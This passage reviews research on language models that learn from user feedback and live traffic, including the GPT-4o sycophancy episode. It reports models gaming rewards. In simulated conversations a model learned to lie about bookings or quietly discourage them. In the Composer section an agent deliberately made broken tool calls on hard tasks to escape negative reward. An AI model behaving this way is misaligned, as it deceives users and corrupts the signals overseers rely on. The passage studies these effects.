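Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing standard safety examples into every round. The examples had little effect on the therapy conversations, even when they made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data, but they did improve the model's scores on the standard tests. A developer who relied on those scores would have concluded that the remedy worked.

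They also used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to exclude harmful conversations from training. They varied its instructions, added a five-point scale of harm, and in one version used the excluded answers as negative examples. These filters often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking conversations, a filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned instead to discourage people from booking at all, which is harder to notice. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful examples, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the remaining borderline ones.

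Filtering doesn't change the ratings, so training still rewards any harmful answer that pleases users and passes the filter. The experiment also made oversight easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers knew what kinds of harm to look for. But GPT-4o-mini is far weaker than current models, and a better judge might recognise the subtler cases, so the 2024 results don't settle how well filters would work today.

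*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports that prior safety training can reduce or increase the harm that a model learns, depending on how the environment is designed. It uses therapy, advice and political conversations modelled on the same four settings, and the model has to recognise susceptible users from the style of their messages. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) finds misalignment in language models that compete for audiences, where the reward is also other people's approval.

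Misalignment may develop even without susceptible users. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that it can grow as a model learns repeatedly from its own outputs, even when the material is benign. In one experiment, the model keeps learning from the feedback of simulated users who offer only encouragement or harmless style preferences, and who accept refusals without complaint. As in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, learning from its own output can therefore cause a model to drift by itself, and any study of user feedback needs a comparison run that isolates this effect.

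### How realistic simulated users are

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their settings are unrealistic, since real booking tools don't fail every time and harmful choices don't reliably lead to good experiences and higher ratings later in the same conversation. They argue that their conclusion holds even if only a small fraction of real users reward harmful answers, and they cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead human evaluators. A later section covers the episode with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which offers evidence from a public assistant.

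Their simulation is much less informative about retention. Simulated users could end a conversation early, but the next round drew from the same pool of openings, so bad treatment never stopped a user from returning. A simulation that let users leave for good would also need to model their reactions accurately. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) examines one reaction, disagreement with the assistant, using real conversations from the public WildChat collection. It cites a comparison of simulated customers with real purchases titled "Simulated customers never walk away". If the same is true of simulated chat users, training loops built on them will tend to miss the people whose departure changes the next round's prompts.

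## Evidence that people's prompts follow the model

In a simulation, researchers decide how users react to a new model. Testing whether d(π) changes in practice requires observing real people as they use different models and ruling out other reasons for changes in their prompts. One experiment did this by randomly assigning people to models, but the models generated images. Studies of conversation logs cover chat assistants and many more people, but those people mostly chose which model to use and when.

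### Running old prompts on a new model

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, recruited 2,059 people online in December 2023 and asked each to reproduce a picture by describing it to an image generator. They randomly assigned participants to DALL-E 2, the more capable DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote every prompt, without telling them which they had. Participants had 25 minutes to send at least ten prompts, and the most successful fifth earned a bonus. The analysis covers the 1,893 people who met the requirements. To score each prompt, the researchers generated ten images from it and averaged their similarity to the target, which they measured with CLIP, a network that represents images as vectors.

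People using a version of DALL-E 3 that left their prompts mostly unchanged scored 0.0164 higher than people using DALL-E 2, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their prompts were also 24 per cent longer, and this difference grew over the ten attempts. Because people were randomly assigned to models, the models must have caused the difference in prompts. So the prompts that a group sends, d(g,π), depend on π.

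To find out how much of the gain came from the changed prompts, the researchers ran each group's prompts through both models. They re-ran everything at the same time, some weeks later, so that unannounced updates to a model could not distort the comparison. The table shows each combination's average score relative to DALL-E 2 prompts on DALL-E 2.

| Prompts written by people using | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
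|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

The better model accounts for 51 per cent of the gain, because the old prompts scored 0.0084 higher on it. The changed prompts account for the rest. On DALL-E 2, the longer prompts did no better than the old ones, within the margin of error, so the extra detail helps only if the model can use it.

The even split is uncertain. The p-value for the effect of the changed prompts is 0.024, which implies a standard error of about 0.0035 and a 95 per cent interval from 0.001 to 0.015. If the model's own contribution is 0.0084, the share due to prompts could be from about a tenth to nearly two thirds.

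This is the same split into learning and steering as in the previous section, with the changed prompts as the steering term. Here steering helped the participants. Their target picture was fixed, so a higher score meant they got closer to what they wanted. Ordinary logs don't show the user's goal, and a higher score can also mean that people have started asking for easier things.

Automatic prompt rewriting by GPT-4 removed 58 per cent of DALL-E 3's advantage, because it often added unwanted detail or altered the meaning. A company that puts such a rewriter in front of its model changes the prompts the model receives, even if its users keep writing the same ones.

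The experiment covers one upgrade between two image models from 2023, with a single session per person. Participants were paid and worked alone, so the experiment could not show whether a better model attracts different people or keeps them longer. Jahani and colleagues expect similar adaptation with text models but leave testing this to later research.

### Settled habits and new arrivals

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) is a later test with text models, but it lacks random assignment. It uses the public WildChat collection, whose contributors got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their conversations. The site offered GPT-3.5 from the start and GPT-4 some months later, and 246 people had more than three conversations with each. The paper compares how these people phrased their requests, leaving out the task itself. A person's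 phrasing barely varied over their last few conversations with GPT-3.5, but their phrasing in the first few with GPT-4 differed from it by about as much as a beginner's phrasing differs from one conversation to another.

This looks like adaptation, but people chose when to switch, and some may have switched because they had a new kind of task. The conversations before and after a switch may also be weeks apart, unlike the neighbouring conversations they are compared with. Data from people who kept using GPT-3.5 over a similar interval would show how much phrasing changes with time alone.

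People who don't switch models form prompting habits quickly. Zhu and colleagues tracked 13 words and phrases, such as "please" and "can you". People who used one in their first five conversations later used it 6 to 49 times as often as people who hadn't.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found similar persistence among 11,905 people who started using Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. The kinds of task people used it for hardly changed over time. Their messages became 6 to 10 per cent more complex, judged by sentence length, and the share of completed tasks rose by at most 2 per cent.

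Copilot's users as a whole changed about three times as much. In a separate sample of about 1,000 conversations a day, simple factual lookups fell from 62 to 49 per cent of tasks over the six months, while text generation rose from 6 to 12 per cent. Most of this change came from new users, who behaved differently from earlier users starting with their first conversations. In the notation of the first section, the group shares w(g,π) changed more than the prompts d(g,π) that each group sends.

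These results are compatible with the image experiment, where participants tried ten times to reproduce the same picture, saw each result immediately and could win money for a close match. Someone who asks an assistant for a recipe has much less reason to experiment.

Averages can also hide people who move in opposite directions. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) fits a separate trend line to each heavy user's signs of emotional involvement, such as pet names. Among people with at least 14 days of use, most lines are flat or falling, but a minority rise. The prompts of that minority are moving towards the kind of conversation that Williams and colleagues simulated.

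None of this shows that the model caused the larger shift. Newcomers may have joined Copilot because it had improved, but they may also have joined because of advertising, or the shift may reflect differences between early and late adopters of any technology.

### The lock-in study

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect of particular model releases. They hypothesize that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back with added authority, and then learn them again, until a population becomes confident of something false.

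In the mathematical model, one assistant and N − 1 users estimate an unknown number. In each round, every user makes a noisy observation and combines all their own observations so far with the assistant's last announced belief. The assistant then combines the users' reported beliefs. It weights each user's stated confidence by λ₁, and users weight the assistant's confidence by λ₂. Users treat the assistant as an independent source, although part of what it tells them is their own earlier opinion. They therefore count the same evidence twice, then the assistant counts it again, and so on.

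Confidence is multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ each time it passes from the users to the assistant and back. If this product is above 1, confidence grows exponentially while the real evidence grows only linearly. New observations soon have almost no effect, so errors in the early ones become permanent, and the group settles on a wrong value with probability 1. If the product is 1 or less, the group converges to the truth.

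With 100 users, both weights need only exceed 0.1 for lock-in. With millions of users, lock-in would seem almost impossible to avoid if λ₁ stayed the same as the number of users grew. But an assistant that averages its users' confidence gives each a weight of 1/(N − 1), and the condition for lock-in becomes λ₂ > 1, which means people must trust the assistant more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to fall as a group grows.

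The model concerns beliefs, which prompts don't usually reveal, so the researchers measured the diversity of the concepts that people mention. They extracted 5.4 million concepts from WildChat and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broad clusters near the root. The diversity score depends on the size of the smallest cluster that contains both concepts in a random pair. It is 1 if that cluster is the whole tree for every pair, and 0 if all the concepts are identical. A score of 0.5 roughly means that pairs share a cluster of 2,300 concepts.

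The main analysis uses the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion, but this is still an indirect measure of people's opinions. Two people on opposite sides of the abortion debate mention much the same concepts, and diversity can fall because people discuss fewer subjects, even if nobody's opinion changes.

### A change of trend at each update

Qiu and colleagues used a regression kink design to isolate the effect of an update. They fitted one curve to diversity before the WildChat site switched to a new version and another to diversity afterward, then tested whether the slope changed abruptly at the switch. Other influences on prompts usually change gradually, so an abrupt change in slope suggests that the update caused it. The data allowed them to test two updates of GPT-3.5 and one of GPT-4.

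On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three updates, with p-values below 0.05. The result for the second GPT-3.5 update was significant on only two of the six measures the researchers tried, and on one of the others the trend turned upwards. Over the whole year, the diversity of value-related concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have been discovering new uses for the models, which would increase diversity.

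They also ran a regression on the most active 1 per cent of users (between 181 and 272 people, depending on the measure) to estimate how diversity changes with each update. It controls for each person's identity, the date, language and several other factors. All six measures fell, two of them significantly (p = 0.030 and 0.035), but neither of those results would pass the usual correction for testing six measures, which requires a p-value below 0.008. On those two measures, the fall per update was small, about a seventh of the standard deviation that the regression leaves unexplained.

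The assumption that outside influences change gradually is doubtful. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) shows that on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common among Claude's users as on an average day in May. By 16 April they had dropped sharply. The share of personal conversations rises from about 35 per cent on weekdays to just under 50 per cent at weekends. With only three dates, one badly timed event could produce a third of the evidence. A smoothly curving trend can also look like a kink if the fitted curves have the wrong shape. Running the same test on dates without an update would show how often kinks appear for other reasons.

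The site's contributors also came and went, so a bend in the overall trend could reflect a change in who was contributing rather than in how individuals wrote prompts. The per-user regression addresses this, but only for very heavy users.

The WildChat site was also separate from ChatGPT, and OpenAI may never have trained on its conversations. Qiu and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter if WildChat resembles ordinary use of GPT models. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat conversations resemble those of the most active Copilot users more than those of typical users, and that many WildChat messages come from programs sending the same template. Trends also differed, with complex information gathering rising from 13 to 19 per cent of tasks on Copilot but falling from 23 to 11 per cent on WildChat, though the periods only partly overlap.

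Even a clean result would show only that people respond to a new version, not that the version had this effect because it learned from users. A model trained on no conversations might also change what people ask. The analysis is therefore more direct evidence about whether the prompt distribution d(π) changes with the model than about lock-in, which also requires the next model to learn from the changed prompts. Qiu and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary.

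### What a shift in prompts costs

Prompts also drift for reasons unrelated to the model, and a company has to cope with the drift whatever its cause. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) uses a framework called LENS to estimate how much the drift hurts performance. The study divides 479,000 English opening prompts from WildChat, with the GPT answers, by period, user group and region. The user groups combine how early people joined with how heavily they used the site.

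In each of 192 settings, the researchers compared two models fine-tuned from the same base model. One was trained on prompts from an earlier period, a different user group or a different region. The other, the "oracle", was trained on prompts from the same source as the test. Both learned to imitate the GPT answers. GPT-4o then judged which of the two answered each of 100 test prompts better. In total, the researchers fine-tuned 81 models from three base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the results for the models trained on shifted prompts. MAUVE measures the similarity between two sets of text, and random samples of WildChat score 0.96.

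| What differs between training and test | Settings | MAUVE | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Seegmiller and Preum summarise these results as an average loss of 73 per cent, which is the share of comparisons lost, not a fall in quality. The average combines one fairly even result with two very lopsided ones. Excluding ties, models trained on older prompts won 46 per cent of their comparisons, and models trained on another user group won 2 per cent. The comparison between periods is the relevant one for a company that retrains on last month's log, unless a release replaces most of its users.

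The oracles' training data partly explains the difference. The oracle for a given month trained on prompts from every month through that one, so it shared much of its data with the older model it was compared with. If the test prompts come from month 5 and the older model has seen months 0 to 2, about half of the oracle's training prompts also come from months 0 to 2, and only a sixth come from month 5. For user groups, the oracle and the model it was compared with each trained on a single, different group. The size of the shift doesn't explain the difference, because prompts differed less between user groups than between periods.

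Templates probably explain more. In a manual check, Seegmiller and Preum found that heavy users often sent the same template with different contents, such as a request for a very short reply with no introduction. An oracle trained on hundreds of these learns exactly which form of answer is wanted. The researchers removed duplicate prompts, but not prompts that only shared a template. MAUVE compares how common different kinds of prompt are, but captures little of how exacting each kind is. Two groups can therefore look similar overall even though one needs answers in a form that an oracle would not learn from the other's prompts.

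In the regional comparison, too, a model did poorly on prompts similar to those it was trained on. The Tokyo and California prompts had a MAUVE score of 0.54, the same as the average between periods, yet the model trained on the Tokyo prompts lost 77 per cent of its comparisons on the Californian ones.

A useful control would be to compare two models trained on separate random samples of WildChat, which should each win about half the time. Seegmiller and Preum used random samples to measure the baseline shift, but not to compare models. A 2 per cent win rate is very low for a model that shares its base with its opponent, and the control would show whether something else in the set-up favours the oracle.

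The losses are consistent with the earlier result that changing the mix of prompts leaves the best policy unchanged, because these models were far from that result's idealised conditions. They trained once on at most 10,000 prompts and adjusted only a small add-on to the network's weights. The comparisons between groups also removed whole populations from the training data, so some kinds of prompt may have been missing. That is a realistic danger for a small, specialised assistant, but the comparison between periods is probably a better guide for a large public one, which sees many kinds of user in every round.

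### Following people from sign-up

Companies can follow people over time in their own logs, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both published results. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the summary of a 2025 study, reports that people who signed up at the same time use ChatGPT more as time passes, and attributes this to better models and newly discovered uses. Both explanations are plausible, but the trend isn't enough to separate their effects, because these people gained experience while the models were improving.

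Anthropic (2026) used data from one week of February to compare people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with more recent users. The experienced users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, according to Claude's own assessment. The difference was 3 points when comparing conversations on the same narrowly defined tasks, and 4 points with further controls for model, purpose and country. For each extra year since sign-up, people's prompts took almost one more year of schooling to understand.

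People may have learned to write better prompts, but the company points out that early adopters may always have been different, for example because more of them were programmers. People who signed up a year ago and gave up are also missing from the sample. The week's data can't show which explanation is right, because everyone was observed at the same time, so people who had used Claude longer had always signed up earlier.

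Following people for longer doesn't fully solve this problem, because the time since sign-up always equals the current date minus the sign-up date. A steady trend in usage can therefore come from experience, from differences between early and late adopters, or from improving models and outside events, and no amount of log data can separate these causes. A sudden change on a release date can help, but an analysis that relies on one faces the same difficulties as the kink design.

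Changes in how people use a model can have several overlapping causes. Anthropic found that coursework fell from 19 to 12 per cent of Claude.ai conversations between its November 2025 and February 2026 samples, while personal use rose from 35 to 42 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 came out around the time of the first sample and Opus 4.6 during the second. Anthropic attributes part of the fall in coursework to school holidays, and also mentions more casual users who began signing up around February. It doesn't estimate how much of the change, if any, was due to the models.

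### Isolating the effect of a release

A company can separate these influences by giving different models to comparable people at the same time. When it releases a new version, it can keep a random tenth of its users on the old one as a holdout group and compare the two groups' prompts over the following months. Suppose the release is on 14 April, and tax questions rise from 1 to 8 per cent of prompts in the holdout group and from 1 to 9 per cent among everyone else. Someone who compared only the prompts before and after the release would attribute an 8-point rise to it, but the share rose by 7 points in the holdout group too, so the release caused only 1 point. The other 7 points belong to the part of the data that Lee and Zrnic's model treats as unaffected by deployment. Companies already run randomised tests on live traffic, which the next section covers, and these could provide such estimates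 if they lasted long enough.

The analysis must account for people who leave. Suppose each group starts with equal numbers of programmers and novelists, who all send the same number of prompts, and the new version causes half of the programmers in its group to leave. The remaining programmers ask the same questions as before, so comparing what each active person asks would show no effect. Comparing all the prompts from each group would show that the programmers' share had fallen from 50 to 33 per cent in the group with the new version.

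A holdout group of existing users can't show how a release changes who signs up, because newcomers respond to the assistant's general reputation. To measure that change, a company would have to release the new version to different regions on randomly chosen dates, then compare regions that have it with regions that don't have it yet. Regions that received it earlier are poor comparisons for later ones, because their users may still be adjusting.

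This staggered release needs many regions, because people in the same place share news, holidays and school terms. Suppose there are 20 regions with 50,000 users each, and differences between regions account for 1 per cent of the variation in what people ask. The million users then provide about as much information as 2,000 unrelated people, by the standard formula for cluster samples.

People also learn from one another, so comparing users of the new and old versions can underestimate the new version's effect. If someone with the new version shows a colleague how to paste in a whole contract, the colleague may try it with the old version. Suppose a full release would raise the share of long documents by 10 percentage points, and people in the holdout group, who keep the old version, pick up 3 of those points from others. The measured effect would then be 7 points. Releasing the new version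 to 10 per cent of users in some cities and 90 per cent in others would reveal this influence. People on the old version have the same assistant in both kinds of city, so a difference between their prompts must come from the people around them.

Researchers outside the companies have fewer options. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen volunteers. This would show how different answers change people's prompts, but not how they change who starts or stops using the assistant.

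A company with prompts from both groups can repeat the calculation of Jahani and colleagues by running each group's prompts through both versions. This works best for opening prompts, because a later message replies to one version's answer and may make no sense after the other's.

The same data can give a rough estimate of s, how strongly people react. In the earlier example of brief and detailed answers, suppose the new version raises the setting θ from 0.5 to 0.6, and each group has 10,000 people. If 53 per cent want detail under the new version and 50 per cent in the holdout group, s is 0.03/0.1 = 0.3. The 95 per cent interval is about 0.16 to 0.44, well below the value of 1 at which retraining no longer settles.

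That estimate is reliable only if people have finished adjusting. In the earlier example of slow responses, the long-run reaction was 1.5 and a tenth of the remaining adjustment happened in each round. With monthly rounds, the experiment would give an estimate of 0.15 after one month, which looks safe, and 1.08 after a year. To get the one-year estimate, the company would have to leave both versions unchanged for the whole year and keep the holdout group on an assistant it had already replaced.

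## Companies that train on their own live traffic

OpenAI was training on its users' prompts before it released ChatGPT. Most of the training prompts for its InstructGPT models, which were versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions, came from customers trying an earlier InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) call the last stage of training a "bandit environment", which presents a random customer prompt, scores the model's response and ends the episode. This stage matches the contextual bandit in the first section, except that an earlier model had influenced what the customers typed.

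### Prompts sent to an earlier model

To start the loop, OpenAI paid contractors to write instructions, because customers rarely sent them to GPT-3, which continues whatever text it receives. OpenAI trained a first model on the contractors' prompts and answers and released a beta version in early 2021. Customers then sent instructions to this model because it could follow them.

In Ouyang and colleagues' examples, a GPT-3 user starts a numbered list of baby names for the model to extend, while an InstructGPT user asks for a list of ideas. The researchers suspected that prompts written for InstructGPT put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they also compared the models on prompts sent to GPT-3. Contractors preferred InstructGPT on both sets. The contrast between the sets suggests that the prompt distribution d(π) depends on the model, but customers chose their own model, so part of the contrast may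 come from differences between the two groups of customers.

OpenAI filtered its traffic before training on it. It used only prompts from the Playground, a web page for trying out models, where a notice told people about the training. It dropped prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, took at most about 200 from any one customer, and removed personal information from the training set. Such rules can greatly change the mix of prompts. For example, if one customer's program sends 10,000 prompts and 100 other customers send 20 each, the first customer accounts for 83 per cent of the traffic but, with a cap of 200, only 9 per cent of the training data. The cap also makes the training mix change less if that customer leaves.

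The researchers split the prompts by user ID, so no user in the training set also appeared in the validation or test sets. This tests whether the model works for people whose prompts it wasn't trained on, but only those who used the same earlier model over the same period. The researchers would have had to split the prompts by date to test how well the model serves people who arrive after the next release.

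The reinforcement learning stage used 31,144 prompts, about six per customer, which implies about 5,200 customers. About 40 contractors, not the customers, ranked the answers, so the earlier model could influence the training data only through the prompts.

### Training on chats by default

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues analysed 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and concluded that all six appear to train on consumers' chats by default. Anthropic asked for consent until September 2025, when it began to include chats unless people opted out. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose policies don't mention the practice, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot. The companies usually exclude business customers' chats.

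*Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reports that most major chatbots still train on consumers' conversations by default. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) includes Grok among the assistants that collect conversations to improve their answers. Google announced in July 2026 that it would train by default on photos and other material that people upload through Search, according to *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (Axios, 2026).

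A privacy policy shows what a company allows itself to do with users' chats, but not how many it uses or at which stage of training. It can also omit a practice. King and colleagues found that OpenAI's policies of May 2025 did not specify whether the company trained on users' feedback, although OpenAI said that same month, after the episode covered below, that it did.

People who opt out of training keep using the assistant, but the company doesn't train on their prompts. Suppose 5 per cent of prompts are about health, and 60 per cent of those come from people who have opted out, compared with 10 per cent of other prompts. Health then makes up only 2.3 per cent of the training data. The company could correct for this by giving more weight to the remaining health prompts, since it can still count the prompts it may not train on.

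Retention periods matter too, because keeping old prompts is one way to make up for kinds of prompt that disappear from live traffic. King and colleagues report that Anthropic keeps chats for five years if users allow training and for 30 days if they don't, while Google's default for Gemini is 18 months.

### Hearts and complaints as rewards

Contractors judge answers to other people's questions, but some companies now learn from the reactions of the people who asked. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart symbol that people can add to answers from Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. About one answer in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers trained a model on a million examples to predict hearts, and used its predictions as an extra reward when they fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned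 users to one of three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Rate of hearts in live use | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as they end a conversation, and answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. Both versions trained on hearts learned to bring conversations to an end, and they asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The version that gave hearts more weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had typed gibberish.

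The 95 per cent interval for the smaller gain runs from 0.7 to 19 per cent. Han and colleagues calculated it as if every prompt were independent, but they randomised by user, and each user can send many prompts. The true interval is therefore wider and may include zero. The evidence for the larger gain is much stronger.

The same study offers some evidence on the split between learning and steering. For ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the researchers compared the predicted hearts on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts with the change in hearts in live tests, and found a correlation of 0.95. Because the prompts were fixed, the predictions could reflect only learning, so shifts in what people asked either had little effect on the live results or changed them in proportion to the effect of learning. The gains from training on hearts were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.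 Han and colleagues report how the rate of hearts changed for each use, but not whether those uses grew as a share of prompts, which the same test could have shown.

They chose hearts partly because hearts were correlated with retention. New users who gave hearts to a share of answers 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week. Users chose whether to give hearts, so this correlation may not be causal. Even if it were entirely causal, the 28 per cent gain raises the share of answers with hearts by only 0.028 percentage points, which would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02 per cent. If the cheerful version did keep more people, the reason would have to be something other than the hearts.

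Users' replies are a more plentiful signal. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that 27 per cent of user messages in WildChat retried an earlier request and included some feedback. The researchers had a model rewrite each unsatisfactory answer using the user's reply, then trained it to prefer the rewrite. The trained models followed instructions better and suited individual users better than the baselines. But the researchers had replaced ChatGPT's original answers with ones from a Llama model, so each complaint was about a different answer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that using the content of feedback from similar logs helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

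Both studies used fixed logs, so neither could show how people react to a model that learns from them. Jin and colleagues expect people to offer more feedback once they know that models use it. If so, the prompts would depend on both how the company trains its model and how the model behaves.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, flatter people, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company started withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward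 signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which score answers to prepared prompts, had generally looked good, but none of those it required before a release measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Such tests measure thumbs ratings, preferences between two answers, and patterns of use. OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, so good ratings showed that the training had worked but not that ratings were a good guide. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

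OpenAI said in a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered "how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time". This could mean that people tire of praise they enjoyed at first, which would change how they rate responses, or that they start to ask for different things. The company's longer account gives some support to the second reading, because it reports that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had not seen as much even a year earlier. Evaluations built on older prompts would have given such conversations too little weight. OpenAI did not estimate how much of this shift its own releases had caused.

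For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in The New York Times, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many versions of a ChatGPT update and tested a handful on users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI released HH. If the groups in the test were comparable, this is direct evidence that changing the model changes how often people return, although the size of the effect is not public.

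Choosing among versions in this way is the outer loop that Krueger and colleagues warned about, in which selection favours a model that changes its own audience. It is less clear how much this selection can do by itself. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a forum post, estimates that such a test provides one bit of information per proposed update, because the company only accepts or rejects it. Picking the best of five versions provides 2.3 bits, still far less than the ratings used in training. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI, in its own review, blamed training that gave too much weight to exchanges users liked.

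HH was the default for only a few days, and neither OpenAI nor the newspaper describes a later model trained on its conversations. But the March version that replaced it stayed in use for months, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was also too flattering.

Retention can also affect the next release through managers' decisions. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. According to four employees, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. OpenAI soon let customers choose among personalities such as "candid" and "friendly". A company can respond this way without training on user data, so an audit of the training pipeline would miss it.

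### Cursor Tab and fresh data every two hours

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI, and it retrains far more often than OpenAI, which had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Its Tab model predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the company trains on whether programmers accept or reject these suggestions, using a model that handles more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is p − 0.25, so the best policy shows it only when p is above 25 per cent.

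The training follows the policy gradient, the slope of the average reward with respect to the model's parameters. It equals the average of

R(x,y) · ∇log π(y|x),

where x is the code, y the suggestion and R the reward. The average must be over suggestions that the current policy made. Suppose there are two possible suggestions for a piece of code. Programmers accept A 40 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, so the average rewards are 0.15 and 0.05. The old version showed each of them half the time, and the current one shows A 90 per cent of the time. With the log-odds of A as the only parameter, the true slope is 0.009, so training should make A still more likely. The same average over the old version's suggestions is −0.015, which would make A less likely although it is better.

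Importance weighting would correct the slope by counting each old A 1.8 times and each old B 0.2 times, but it has the drawbacks described earlier. Cursor instead releases each new checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and collects fresh data from it, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours per step.

Fresh data solve the problem for the suggestions but not for the code. An accepted suggestion becomes part of the file, and the next request includes it in the prompt x. The prompts therefore depend on earlier policies even if the same people work on the same projects. Suppose programmers rewrite 2 per cent of their code each day, and a constant share of the new code comes from accepted suggestions. In the long run, half of the surviving code from Tab is more than 34 days old. With a new checkpoint every two hours, that half comes from models more than 400 checkpoints back. The distribution map d(π)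 describes this badly because it has no memory, so the transition map of Brown and colleagues, which does, fits better.

The new Tab model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Combining these figures gives a rise of only about 1 per cent in accepted suggestions per request, so the benefit was mostly fewer interruptions. The reward was meant to reduce interruptions, but the result also shows that an acceptance rate can rise because a model makes fewer suggestions.

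People's willingness to accept a suggestion may also depend on past suggestions. Jackson and colleagues mention that GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a filter whose inputs included whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. Any link between past and current acceptance may reflect trust in the tool, which would be rating feedback, or simply that some code is easier to predict.

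### Composer and its reward hacks

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands on request. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that each cycle takes about five hours. It collects billions of tokens from the current checkpoint, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the weights and runs a set of benchmarks before release. They argue for live data because a computer is easy to simulate but the person using it is not, a weakness of the laboratory loops described earlier. However, live rewards come only from people who keep using the product.

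In A/B tests, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and waiting time fell by 10.3 per cent. Faster answers may have reduced complaints, so the fall in dissatisfied messages doesn't necessarily mean the edits improved.

Composer also learned to exploit the rewards. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. On tasks where it was likely to fail, Composer began to make broken calls deliberately. Failed attempts received a negative reward, which made attempts less likely, while broken calls received no score. Since probabilities add up to one, some of the probability lost by attempts went to broken calls. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

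Here the model steered its own training distribution through the company's data filter, without any change in the users. Suppose Composer succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails on the rest, with a reward of 1 for each success and −1 for each failure. Its average reward is 0.8. If it instead makes a broken tool call on every task it would have failed, the filter removes those examples and the average rises to 1, though nobody gets better code.

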